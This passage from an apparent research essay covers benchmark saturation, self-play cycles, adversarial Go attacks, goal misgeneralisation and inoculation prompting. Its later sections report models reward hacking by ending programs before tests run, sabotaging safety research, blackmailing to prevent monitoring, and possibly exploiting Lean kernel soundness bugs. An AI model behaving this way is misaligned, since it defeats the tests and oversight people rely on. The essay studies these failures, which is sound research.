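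There is not enough evidence to tell what the model could do without cheating. METR or anyone else with access could close the loopholes and run the same tasks again, although the model might then find new ones. The upper two values would be doubtful even without cheating, because METR had said in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro

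The SWE-bench tests have gone through three versions in what looks like an arms race. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released the original in 2023, using real problems from open-source Python projects and the tests that came with their fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software developers had checked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI had released Pro in 2025 with longer tasks, some from private code.

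Some of the faults behind these changes were errors in the tests that would have existed whether or not anyone had trained a system to pass them. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. The developers who checked the tasks in 2024 had missed these errors. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate.

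OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers a published fix can pass without being able to solve a similar new problem, which makes the score a weaker measure of ability. This can happen without anyone trying to raise the score, because developers train on large collections of public code. It becomes optimisation against the benchmark if they deliberately train on the tasks or keep whichever version of a model scores best on them. If a faulty test accepts only the original programmers' solution, a model that remembers that solution will pass, while one that finds a different correct solution will fail.

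Exploits are the faults that most resemble counterstrategies. Rajan's audit showed that models told to cheat could pass many of Verified's test suites with wrong patches. Thaman notes that an agent working on SWE-bench can read the test files, which makes exploits easier to write. These findings show that the benchmark could be exploited, but not how much exploits contributed to any published score.

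A benchmark without faults can also lose its usefulness when real progress brings the best models to about the same score. Leaks and exploits can produce the same pattern. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had lost much of their ability to separate leading models. These made up 54.5 per cent of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old, so age made only a moderate difference.

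Different checks distinguish these causes. Programmers can find faulty tests by writing correct solutions and seeing whether they pass. They can detect leaks by giving the model new problems of similar difficulty, since a model that relies on memory should do worse on them. They can find exploits by inspecting the patches that pass, and repeat the inspection on models trained more against such tests to see whether optimisation makes exploits more common. Only an increase in exploits with more training would support the claim that designers must keep finding new measures because optimisation keeps producing new strategies.

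## Rewards that depend on opponents

Rewards that a system earns by beating other learning systems resemble fitness most closely. The score for a given strategy changes whenever the opponents improve, even if no designer revises the reward function.

### The same play with a different score

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Coevolutionary algorithms do something similar with populations. They copy and randomly alter the individuals that score best against the current members of a rival population. In both cases a policy's training objective has the form

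$$J(\pi,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim q}\left[G(\pi,\pi')\right]$$

where $q$ is the current mix of opponents and $G$ is the result of a game, say 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a player who always chooses rock averages 0.7 against opponents who play scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other moves 20 per cent each. If the opponents switch to 60 per cent paper and 20 per cent each of the other moves, the average drops to 0.3, although neither the player nor the rules have changed.

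The computed sense is still definite, because the rules fix $G$ and the opponents are one of its inputs. A score reported without its opponents is incomplete, as Astra's score was until we named the harness. The indicated sense is harder to determine, because designers usually want skill at the game in general, and a score against the current opponents may be poor evidence of that.

### The Red Queen problem

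If two evenly matched chess players improve equally, each still wins half of their games, so their scores don't show the improvement. Scores can also rise without lasting progress. If one population plays mostly rock, its rivals score higher by switching to paper. The first population then does better by switching to scissors, the rivals switch to rock, and so on. Each switch raises the score of the population that makes it, but both populations eventually return to the strategies they started with.

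Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, trace the name to Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that the species in a given group die out at a constant rate, however long the group has had to adapt. Cartlidge and Bullock consider plots of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each point is scored against different opponents.

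In 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to distinguish steady progress from cycling. After a run ends, the best individual of each generation in one population plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. The experimenter shades each result on a grid. Steady progress should make the shading change smoothly, because later individuals beat older opponents by larger margins. Cycling should produce diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones. Biologists' time-shift experiments also test individuals against opponents from earlier generations.

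Real grids are rarely so clear. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. To see what might cause the tartan, they evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. With a simple genetic code, the populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and regular bands appeared. But irregular cycling and random drift both produced tartan, so an experimenter can't tell from the pattern alone which of them took place.

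Even a perfectly smooth grid covers only past opponents, so it can't show progress against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) call progress against new opponents global, and distinguish it from local progress, against current competitors, and historical progress, against ancient ones. They report that competitive coevolution experiments had so far shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and that most ended in cycles of abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. But self-play has produced Go and chess programs that beat human players they never trained against, so the finding can't hold for all learning against opponents.

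### Number games

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) defines three games in which the players are numbers and their skill is known independently of the results. An experimenter can therefore compare a player's actual quality with its score against its current opponents.

Even these games can go wrong. If one population's numbers are all near 90 and the other's are all near 20, the same population wins every game and selection can't favour a 91 over a 90. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement. If players have two numbers but their opponents test only one, the players may improve on that one and neglect the other. The results can also form a cycle, even though everyone knows what would count as improvement.

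In the game with cycles, each player has a pair of numbers, and higher is better for each number. When two players meet, the game compares only the number on which they are closer. Funes and Pujals give an example in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. The player (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) because their first numbers are closer and 0 is more than −1. On the second number, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) and (2, 1) beats (0, 0).

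Funes and Pujals prove that the simplest possible search method makes progress in this game instead of going round in circles. The method makes a small random change to a player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. On average, the player moves towards the centre of mass of all the changes that would win. If changes are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, each accepted change raises both of the player's numbers by about 0.12 on average. Later players therefore beat early ones almost every time.

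The search does worse in other games. If the winning changes balance exactly, their centre of mass is at zero and the player wanders at random, even if it chooses the best of many changes at each step. Funes and Pujals also describe a deceptive game, in which the centre of mass lies among the losing changes. Every new player beats the one before it, yet the chance that it would beat a distant ancestor tends to zero. Their proofs assume that the same changes win wherever the player is and that the numbers can grow without limit. On a bounded region, the search may never settle on the best player even if there is one. So whether cycles stop progress depends on how they are arranged, and it can't be determined from a record of wins over immediate predecessors.

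### When one rating is enough

Chess organisations summarise results with Elo ratings, one number per player, which predict each game from the difference between the two players' ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, work out exactly when one number per player is enough. They convert each probability of winning $p_{ij}$ into log-odds,

$$A_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}.$$

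Player $i$ wins half its games against an opponent when its log-odds are 0, about 73 per cent when they are 1, and about 88 per cent when they are 2. Its rating $r_i$ is the average of its log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting 0 for itself. Two examples with three players show what this average can miss.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 |
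| A over C | 2 | −1 |
| Ratings of A, B and C | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of log-odds round the loop A–B–C–A | 0 | 3 |

In the first case, the differences between the ratings reproduce every result exactly. In the second, C beats A, so the players form a cycle. All three have a rating of zero, which predicts even matches, although in every match one side wins 73 per cent of the time. The last row gives the general test. Ratings can reproduce all the results if and only if

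$$A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}=0$$

for every three players.

Any table of log-odds between players can be written as $A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij}$. The difference in ratings, $r_i-r_j$, is transitive, so it ranks the players in a single order. The remainder, $C_{ij}$, is cyclic and averages zero for each player. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1.25, while C beats A with log-odds of 0.5. The ratings of A, B and C are then 0.25, 0 and −0.25, and the remainder is a cycle in which each player beats the next with log-odds of 1. A has the highest rating but loses to C more often than it wins.

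Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle like this among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70 per cent of games, the second beat a program called Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the first version in 60 per cent. The Elo ratings, fitted to eight programs, picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two further numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and predicted the log-odds as

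$$r_i-r_j+u_iv_j-v_iu_j.$$

This formula can represent a cycle by placing players round a circle. It picked the right favourite in all three pairings, and over the eight programs it reduced the total error from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that gain is expected, because three numbers per program will fit 28 pairings better than one. But the cyclic part of the results is as definite as the transitive part, and a measure with more than one number can represent it.

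Cycles can occur without a game. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three people who each rank three alternatives.

In that paper's example, the first person ranks the three options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Developers who train a reward model on several people's comparisons could face the same problem. Each person's preferences may be definite even if no single way of scoring the answers agrees with every majority.

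### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Another weakness of ratings is that they depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time (log-odds of 4.6). All three have a rating of zero. If someone enters a second copy of C, A's rating falls to −1.15 and B's rises to 1.15, because B now has two easy opponents and A has two hard ones. A developer could raise a program's rating just by adding copies of a program it beats.

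Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to prevent this. Two hypothetical managers each choose a team, which is a weighted mix of players, and each wants the higher expected log-odds. At a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can gain by changing teams. There may be several equilibrium teams, so the method takes the most evenly spread one and scores each player by its average log-odds against that team. In the first case in the table, the team is A alone, and the scores are 0, −1 and −2. In the second case, the team has equal shares of all three players, and everyone scores 0. Adding a second copy of C splits C's share between the two copies and changes no scores.

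However, a small change in results can make the scores jump. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1.5, while A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, all three players score 0. If A has the slightest edge, the team becomes A alone and B's score drops to −1.5. A few extra games between A and C could decide whether B looks equal to the others or much worse.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. One manager chose players and the other chose the games hardest for them. The human baseline tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the benchmark had made AI systems look better than humans because it contained too many games that suited the systems. The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because at an equilibrium every player on the team gets the same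 score. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports some counter-intuitive effects of Nash averaging.

The method cannot correct for a poor pool of players. It ignores any difference between players that doesn't affect a result in the data, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

How much cycles matter in practice depends on where they occur. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is transitive strength and the width at each height is the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape, and found it in nine real games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese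 chess) between people on a website, with the most cycles among players of middling strength.

If a game has this shape, a single rating works reasonably well for comparing players of very different strength but poorly for comparing players near the middle. The shape also explains why developers often train against a varied population. A policy near the middle can keep beating its latest opponent without getting stronger overall, but beating many different opponents at once is more likely to require greater strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) goes further and proposes that learning should aim to discover a game's underlying strategic components and master each of them, which results against any single opponent could not measure.

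### A limited set of tests

None of this answers the objection that the number of possible opponents is unlimited, so no finite set of tests can measure skill. The best answer is in de Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, a short version of their *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004). They call the players being evaluated "learners". A test can be an opponent or anything else that gives each learner a result.

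One learner dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. We can determine dominance without running every possible test if we have a complete evaluation set. A set is complete if, for any learners $a$ and $b$, whenever $a$ does better than $b$ on some possible test, $a$ also does better than $b$ on some test in the set. If $a$ dominates $b$ on such a set, $b$ can't do better than $a$ on any possible test, because otherwise $b$ would also do better on some test in the set.

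With $n$ learners, there are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick one learner to do better than another, and one test is enough for each. De Jong and Pollack give the slightly looser limit of $n^2$. Ten learners never need more than 90 tests, even if there are infinitely many possible ones. They illustrate this with three learners and three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
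| Learner 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learner 3 dominates learner 1. Learner 2 is not comparable with either, because only learner 2 passes test 3, and each of the others passes a test that learner 2 fails. None of the tests is redundant here. For example, only test 1 separates learner 3 from learner 1.

Far fewer dimensions are often enough. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, De Jong describes a small version of Nim in which players take matches from a row of one and a row of three. There are 144 strategies, but only six ways of playing first and nine ways of playing second give different results. A first player's position on two scales determines its result against all nine ways of playing second.

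De Jong and Pollack also turned the idea into an algorithm that rewards tests for separating learners and replaces a learner only with one that dominates it. The algorithm made stable progress on several number games where the standard methods they compared it with failed. In one of these games, each test checks a learner only on the test's own highest number. The tests (8, 3) and (9, 2) both check the first number, so they pass a learner with (10, 1) and fail one with (7, 7). Adding the test (2, 6), which checks the second number, reveals the first learner's weakness, because that learner fails it and the second passes.

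The theorem assumes that the results reflect the qualities that matter, so that a learner is better in some respect exactly when some test gives it a better result. It also assumes that the results are known, but experimenters can only estimate them when games involve chance. The theorem guarantees that a small set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The search is certain to succeed only in the limit, and only if it keeps generating every possible test with some probability. The bound on the set's size also applies only to a given group of learners. Each new learner may require up to $2n$ further tests, so the set can keep growing as training continues, though at a known maximum rate.

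The result is also not a single number. If we use rock, paper and scissors as tests of one another, each move does better than each of the others on some test, so none dominates. The comparison avoids cycles only by leaving all three unranked. It also ignores the size and number of defeats, since doing slightly worse on one test prevents a policy from dominating another just as much as doing far worse on a thousand. The theorem therefore shows that a group of policies can still be measured when the tests are unlimited, but not that the group can be completely ranked.

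Ranking players, or even picking a winner, requires a definition of winning. Sevan Ficici, another researcher on coevolution, called this definition a solution concept. In rock-paper-scissors, rock has the best average result against opponents who mostly play scissors, while mixing all three moves equally has the best worst-case result. If the standard is to keep every move that no other move dominates, all three stay. A search can make progress by one of these standards and not by another, so whether it is progressing is a question of fact only after the designers have chosen a standard.

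### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go provides the clearest evidence that a pool of opponents can fail to expose serious weaknesses. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. The adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

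In the best-known attack, called the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that its opponent is about to capture the ring. KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training games, eventually raising their share to a few tenths of a per cent. Later versions defended well against the original adversary.

New adversaries still beat them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one won 91 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo version from the end of 2023, which examined 512 positions per move. This adversary used an exploit without a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. The exploit worked less well when KataGo searched much further. Another adversary used a ring and won 56 per cent of its games against a stronger version from May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The two rates don't measure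 a trend, because the targets, the adversaries and the amount of search all differ. In both cases, the defence stopped a known opponent but left a weakness that a new one could exploit.

A win meant the same under the rules throughout, so the computed sense never changed, but the evidence about KataGo's skill did. Its self-play results indicated how well it played against opponents like itself, which were not a complete set of tests. The missing tests had always been possible, but only a search aimed at KataGo found them. The spinning-top account doesn't rule this out, because a program can play far better than any human and still fall well short of perfect play.

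The ratings discussed earlier differ widely for such a program. Suppose that KataGo beats each of 99 equally strong ordinary players 99 per cent of the time. Its rating is 4.55. Then add an adversary that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time but loses to each ordinary player 99 per cent of the time (an invented figure). KataGo's rating only falls to 4.47, because one bad matchup hardly affects an average over a hundred. Under Nash averaging, KataGo, the adversary and the ordinary players form a cycle, and all of them score 0. The average is the better guide for choosing a strong practice partner, while the Nash score is better for deciding whether to bet on KataGo against an opponent who has studied its games.

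## What the trained system learns from the reward

A score from tests or opponents covers only the situations in which the system is scored. The aim the system learns from the reward (the learned sense) also affects its behaviour in all other situations, and several possible aims usually fit the same history of rewards.

### How a reward changes a policy

Developers often train systems with policy-gradient methods. After an output $y$ for a task $x$ earns a reward $R$, these methods change the system's parameters $\theta$ by

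$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in $\theta$ that increases the probability of $y$ fastest, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $b$ is an average reward against which $R$ is compared. The reward determines only whether $y$ becomes more or less probable, and by how much. In the usual set-up, the policy doesn't receive $R$ as an input, and it need not contain a representation of $R$.

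In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents trained with rewards probably won't value reward mainly for its own sake. Suppose someone rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Recognising rubbish and picking it up lead to the reward, so training strengthens those tendencies. A cleverer version of the robot may work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. The robot even has a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

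Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot's goal is always the only red object in sight, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose main aim is to maximise it.

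This reply shows that we can't infer that a system pursues reward just because training selects for high scores. It doesn't rule out that possibility, though, and there are reasons to expect some systems to pursue reward. Turner accepts that training would strengthen thoughts about reward if an agent already had them when it acted, and a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards and scoring before reinforcement learning begins. He also accepts that a varied curriculum might favour reward, because an agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets can apply "do what scores well" to both tasks, whereas a desire to reach exits helps only with mazes.

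Whether reward is the system's target also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn to predict rewards and then choose the plan with the highest prediction, so reward is their target. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because policy-gradient training could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward.

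Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Reward hacking alone does not show this preference. A model that copies the expected outputs into its program may be pursuing either reward or passed tests, and ordinary training rarely separates the two.

### Rewards that behaviour can't distinguish

Even a complete record of what a system does would leave some doubt about which reward it pursues. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

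$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Over an endless history with bounded potentials, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's total reward from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may alter the best policy unless we make assumptions about the environment.

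An example with two states shows how different the two rewards can look. An agent can stay in its present state or move to the other one. The original reward is 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$, the rewards are:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 |
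| B to A | 0 | −10 |

The original reward gives the agent points for each step it spends in B. The shaped reward gives points once, when the agent enters B, and deducts the same amount when it leaves. Under either reward, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there gets a total of 10, and one that keeps moving back and forth gets about 5.3.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* takes this further for algorithms that store an estimate of the future reward from each action. Suppose one learner gets the bonus and starts with estimates of 0 everywhere, while another gets the wage and starts with estimates of 10 for actions in B and 0 for actions in A. When they first move from A to B, the first learner computes $10+0.9\times0=10$ and the second computes $1+0.9\times10=10$. They make the same updates from then on, and for a broad class of policies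 their behaviour is indistinguishable. There may be no fact about which of the two rewards such a learner pursues, but it doesn't matter which one we use to describe it, just as it doesn't matter whether we give a room's temperature as 20°C or 68°F.

Other ambiguities do matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains open about a reward even with unlimited data of various kinds:

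| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choices of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| The exact total reward of every full history | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards for moves that can't be reached |
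| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Perfect comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves, and at least the scale of the reward |

Noisy comparisons reveal how much better one option is, while perfect ones reveal only which is better, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. In the standard formula for such noise, with its scale set to 1, if a judge picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, that option is better by 1. Noisy comparisons lose this advantage if people's mistakes don't follow the formula.

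The second row of the table matters when conditions change. Suppose that opening a box yields a coin or a stone with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either, and another gives 2 for a coin and 0 for a stone. Both average 1, so the expert behaves the same under both. If every box in a new environment contains a stone, opening one is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when actions have different results in a new environment, data on the expert's behaviour may place no limit on which actions are optimal there under the inferred reward.

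These theorems are about inferring a reward from data, so they apply to a trained network only if it pursues some reward in the first place. If it does, we can tell a lack of evidence from a lack of fact by asking whether the candidate rewards would ever lead to different behaviour. The wage and the bonus never would if the discount factor stays the same. The two rewards for opening boxes would, so we can get the missing evidence by putting the system in a place where they disagree. (A sceptic like Kripke's would deny that any test is enough, but that applies to words as much as to rewards.)

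### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "run right" and "reach the wall" all fitted the rewards equally well.

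Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It reached the coin somewhat more often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see the coin would, so the coin may have had some influence. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar remedy, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

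The reward was accurate throughout, since the agent received 10 exactly when it got the coin. In training, a high score also reliably indicated that it had got the coin. The computed and indicated senses therefore matched what the designers wanted, and only the learned sense differed. More training levels did not remove the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that learned the wrong goal after 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. A second agent in that study went for the coin. It had the same reward information but used a different algorithm, which also learned from the new levels without receiving any rewards there.

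Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end permeable, to test whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward to help train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images they were not clearly different when a coin was visible. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, although the actor had learned to run right.

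Before these tests, an observer who had seen only the training levels lacked evidence about what the agent had learned, even though its trained parameters already determined how it would act when the coin or the wall changed. But the parameters did not determine a single answer to what the agent values, because the actor and the critic differ, and more tests would only confirm the difference. The actor's values are the relevant ones for predicting behaviour, since the actor chooses the moves.

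In a maze experiment, the same researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The rewards had favoured neither colour nor shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the algorithm or the way the game displayed the objects.

### The same reward with a different prompt

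The CoinRun training levels were consistent with more than one aim. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which they changed what a model learned by changing how they described the task. They trained models in real coding environments that allowed exploits. The models learned to use the exploits and then also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

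Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed, and hinted in the instructions at exploits such as ending the program before any test ran. In some runs they also told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight came from an automated auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent monitoring or frame a colleague for an offence.

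By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly 100 per cent of attempts. Without the added statement, the five hacking runs had misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above those of models that never learned to hack. With the statement, their scores were about the same as those models' scores. The scoring procedure, and therefore the computed sense, was the same in both conditions. The programs written and the rewards they earned during training differed, because a prompt changes what a model writes and can make it discover exploits sooner.

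Jose and Stastny also changed the context before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers about hacking were then favourable, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. Part of the rise came from the documents themselves, which increased misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario before any rewards. The difference between the two groups remained when they excluded that scenario. A model's statements about a reward can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from that reward.

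Another set of about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents justified its ethical judgements by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the rewards had much effect alone. The same rewards for the same exploits taught this style of moral reasoning to one model and not to another because only the first had been trained on the documents.

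### How robust the effect is

Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the effect in open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A benefit would be hard to detect if hacking causes little wider misbehaviour in a model, so this result limits how far the effect generalises more than it refutes it. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one environment.

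Evidence also comes from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples instead of receiving rewards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that models learned less of an unwanted behaviour when the training prompts asked for it. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

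A model can learn a behaviour and still rarely show it without the training prompt. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, and the models behaved well under ordinary prompts. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and telling them that they wrote insecure code did so to some degree. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models used an exploit nearly every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a less clean separation on coding tasks, where average hacking rates after inoculation ranged from 23 to 45 per cent depending on the evaluation prompt.

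A simpler explanation for these results may be that a model links whatever it learns to the exact prompt it saw in training. Removing any fixed prompt would then weaken the behaviour, whatever the prompt said. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* by repeating seven set-ups from the two 2025 papers. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), they attribute part of the effect to this link. The link probably doesn't explain all of Jose and Stastny's result, because their models without inoculation also trained with a fixed prompt, identical except for the added statement. But a model may link a behaviour more easily to a more distinctive prompt, so a better control would add a neutral statement of the same length.

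The two explanations differ on why the prompt matters, but both imply that the same reward teaches a model different things in different contexts. The learned sense therefore depends on the starting model, the algorithm, the range of tasks and what the model takes the task to be, as well as on the scoring operations. This undermines the premise, in the arms-race argument as restated for rewards, that only the measures can fix a reward's meaning. An engineer who knew every line of the scoring program would still not know whether training had produced a model that cheats only when told it may or one that also blackmails people. The difference in behaviour is definite, and tests can reveal it. If a model hacks under one prompt but not another, there may be no single answer to what it pursues until we name the prompt.

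## Conditions under which an objective keeps its meaning

A reward can keep its meaning under optimisation in special cases, such as a finite set of policies that it never ranks in the wrong order, or a fixed group of players with a complete set of tests. Developers who can't arrange such a case can instead pick a goal defined by a procedure, restrain the optimiser, or claim less about what the reward means.

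### Goals that a procedure defines

The rules of chess define what it is to win. If a system earns a reward of 1 for each legal win, and legal wins are all its designers want, then

$$P(Q=1\mid R=1,\ \pi)=1\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

No new strategy can weaken the connection between the objective and winning under the rules. But KataGo's defeats showed that designers who want skill against every opponent want something the rules do not define.

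The assumption that the scoring program applies the rules is the first to fail under stronger optimisation. If the program keeps the position in a file that the system can edit, the system could put the opposing king in checkmate without playing a legal move. The program would reward this even though it isn't a win by the rules.

Mathematical proof is a more useful example than a game, because proofs have value beyond entertainment. Mathematicians write statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, whose kernel checks that every step follows. If a system has to prove a given formal statement, and the kernel works, an accepted proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whatever strategy produced it.

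### Faults in the checker and in the statement

The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. For malicious attempts, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the statement in a trusted environment, with a placeholder for the proof. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks that it proves the same statement, and replays it in the kernel. The manual says this should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. Training a system on proofs that Lean accepts looks like such a case even if the system has no aim of its own, because training reinforces any output that passes the check.

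According to Lean's documentation, Comparator's guarantee also holds only if the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. If a second, independent kernel is used, only one of the two has to be correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that some soundness bugs entered the kernel when developers extended it for Lean's fourth version. A soundness bug can let a checker accept a proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an optimiser that found such a bug could use it to get any theorem accepted.

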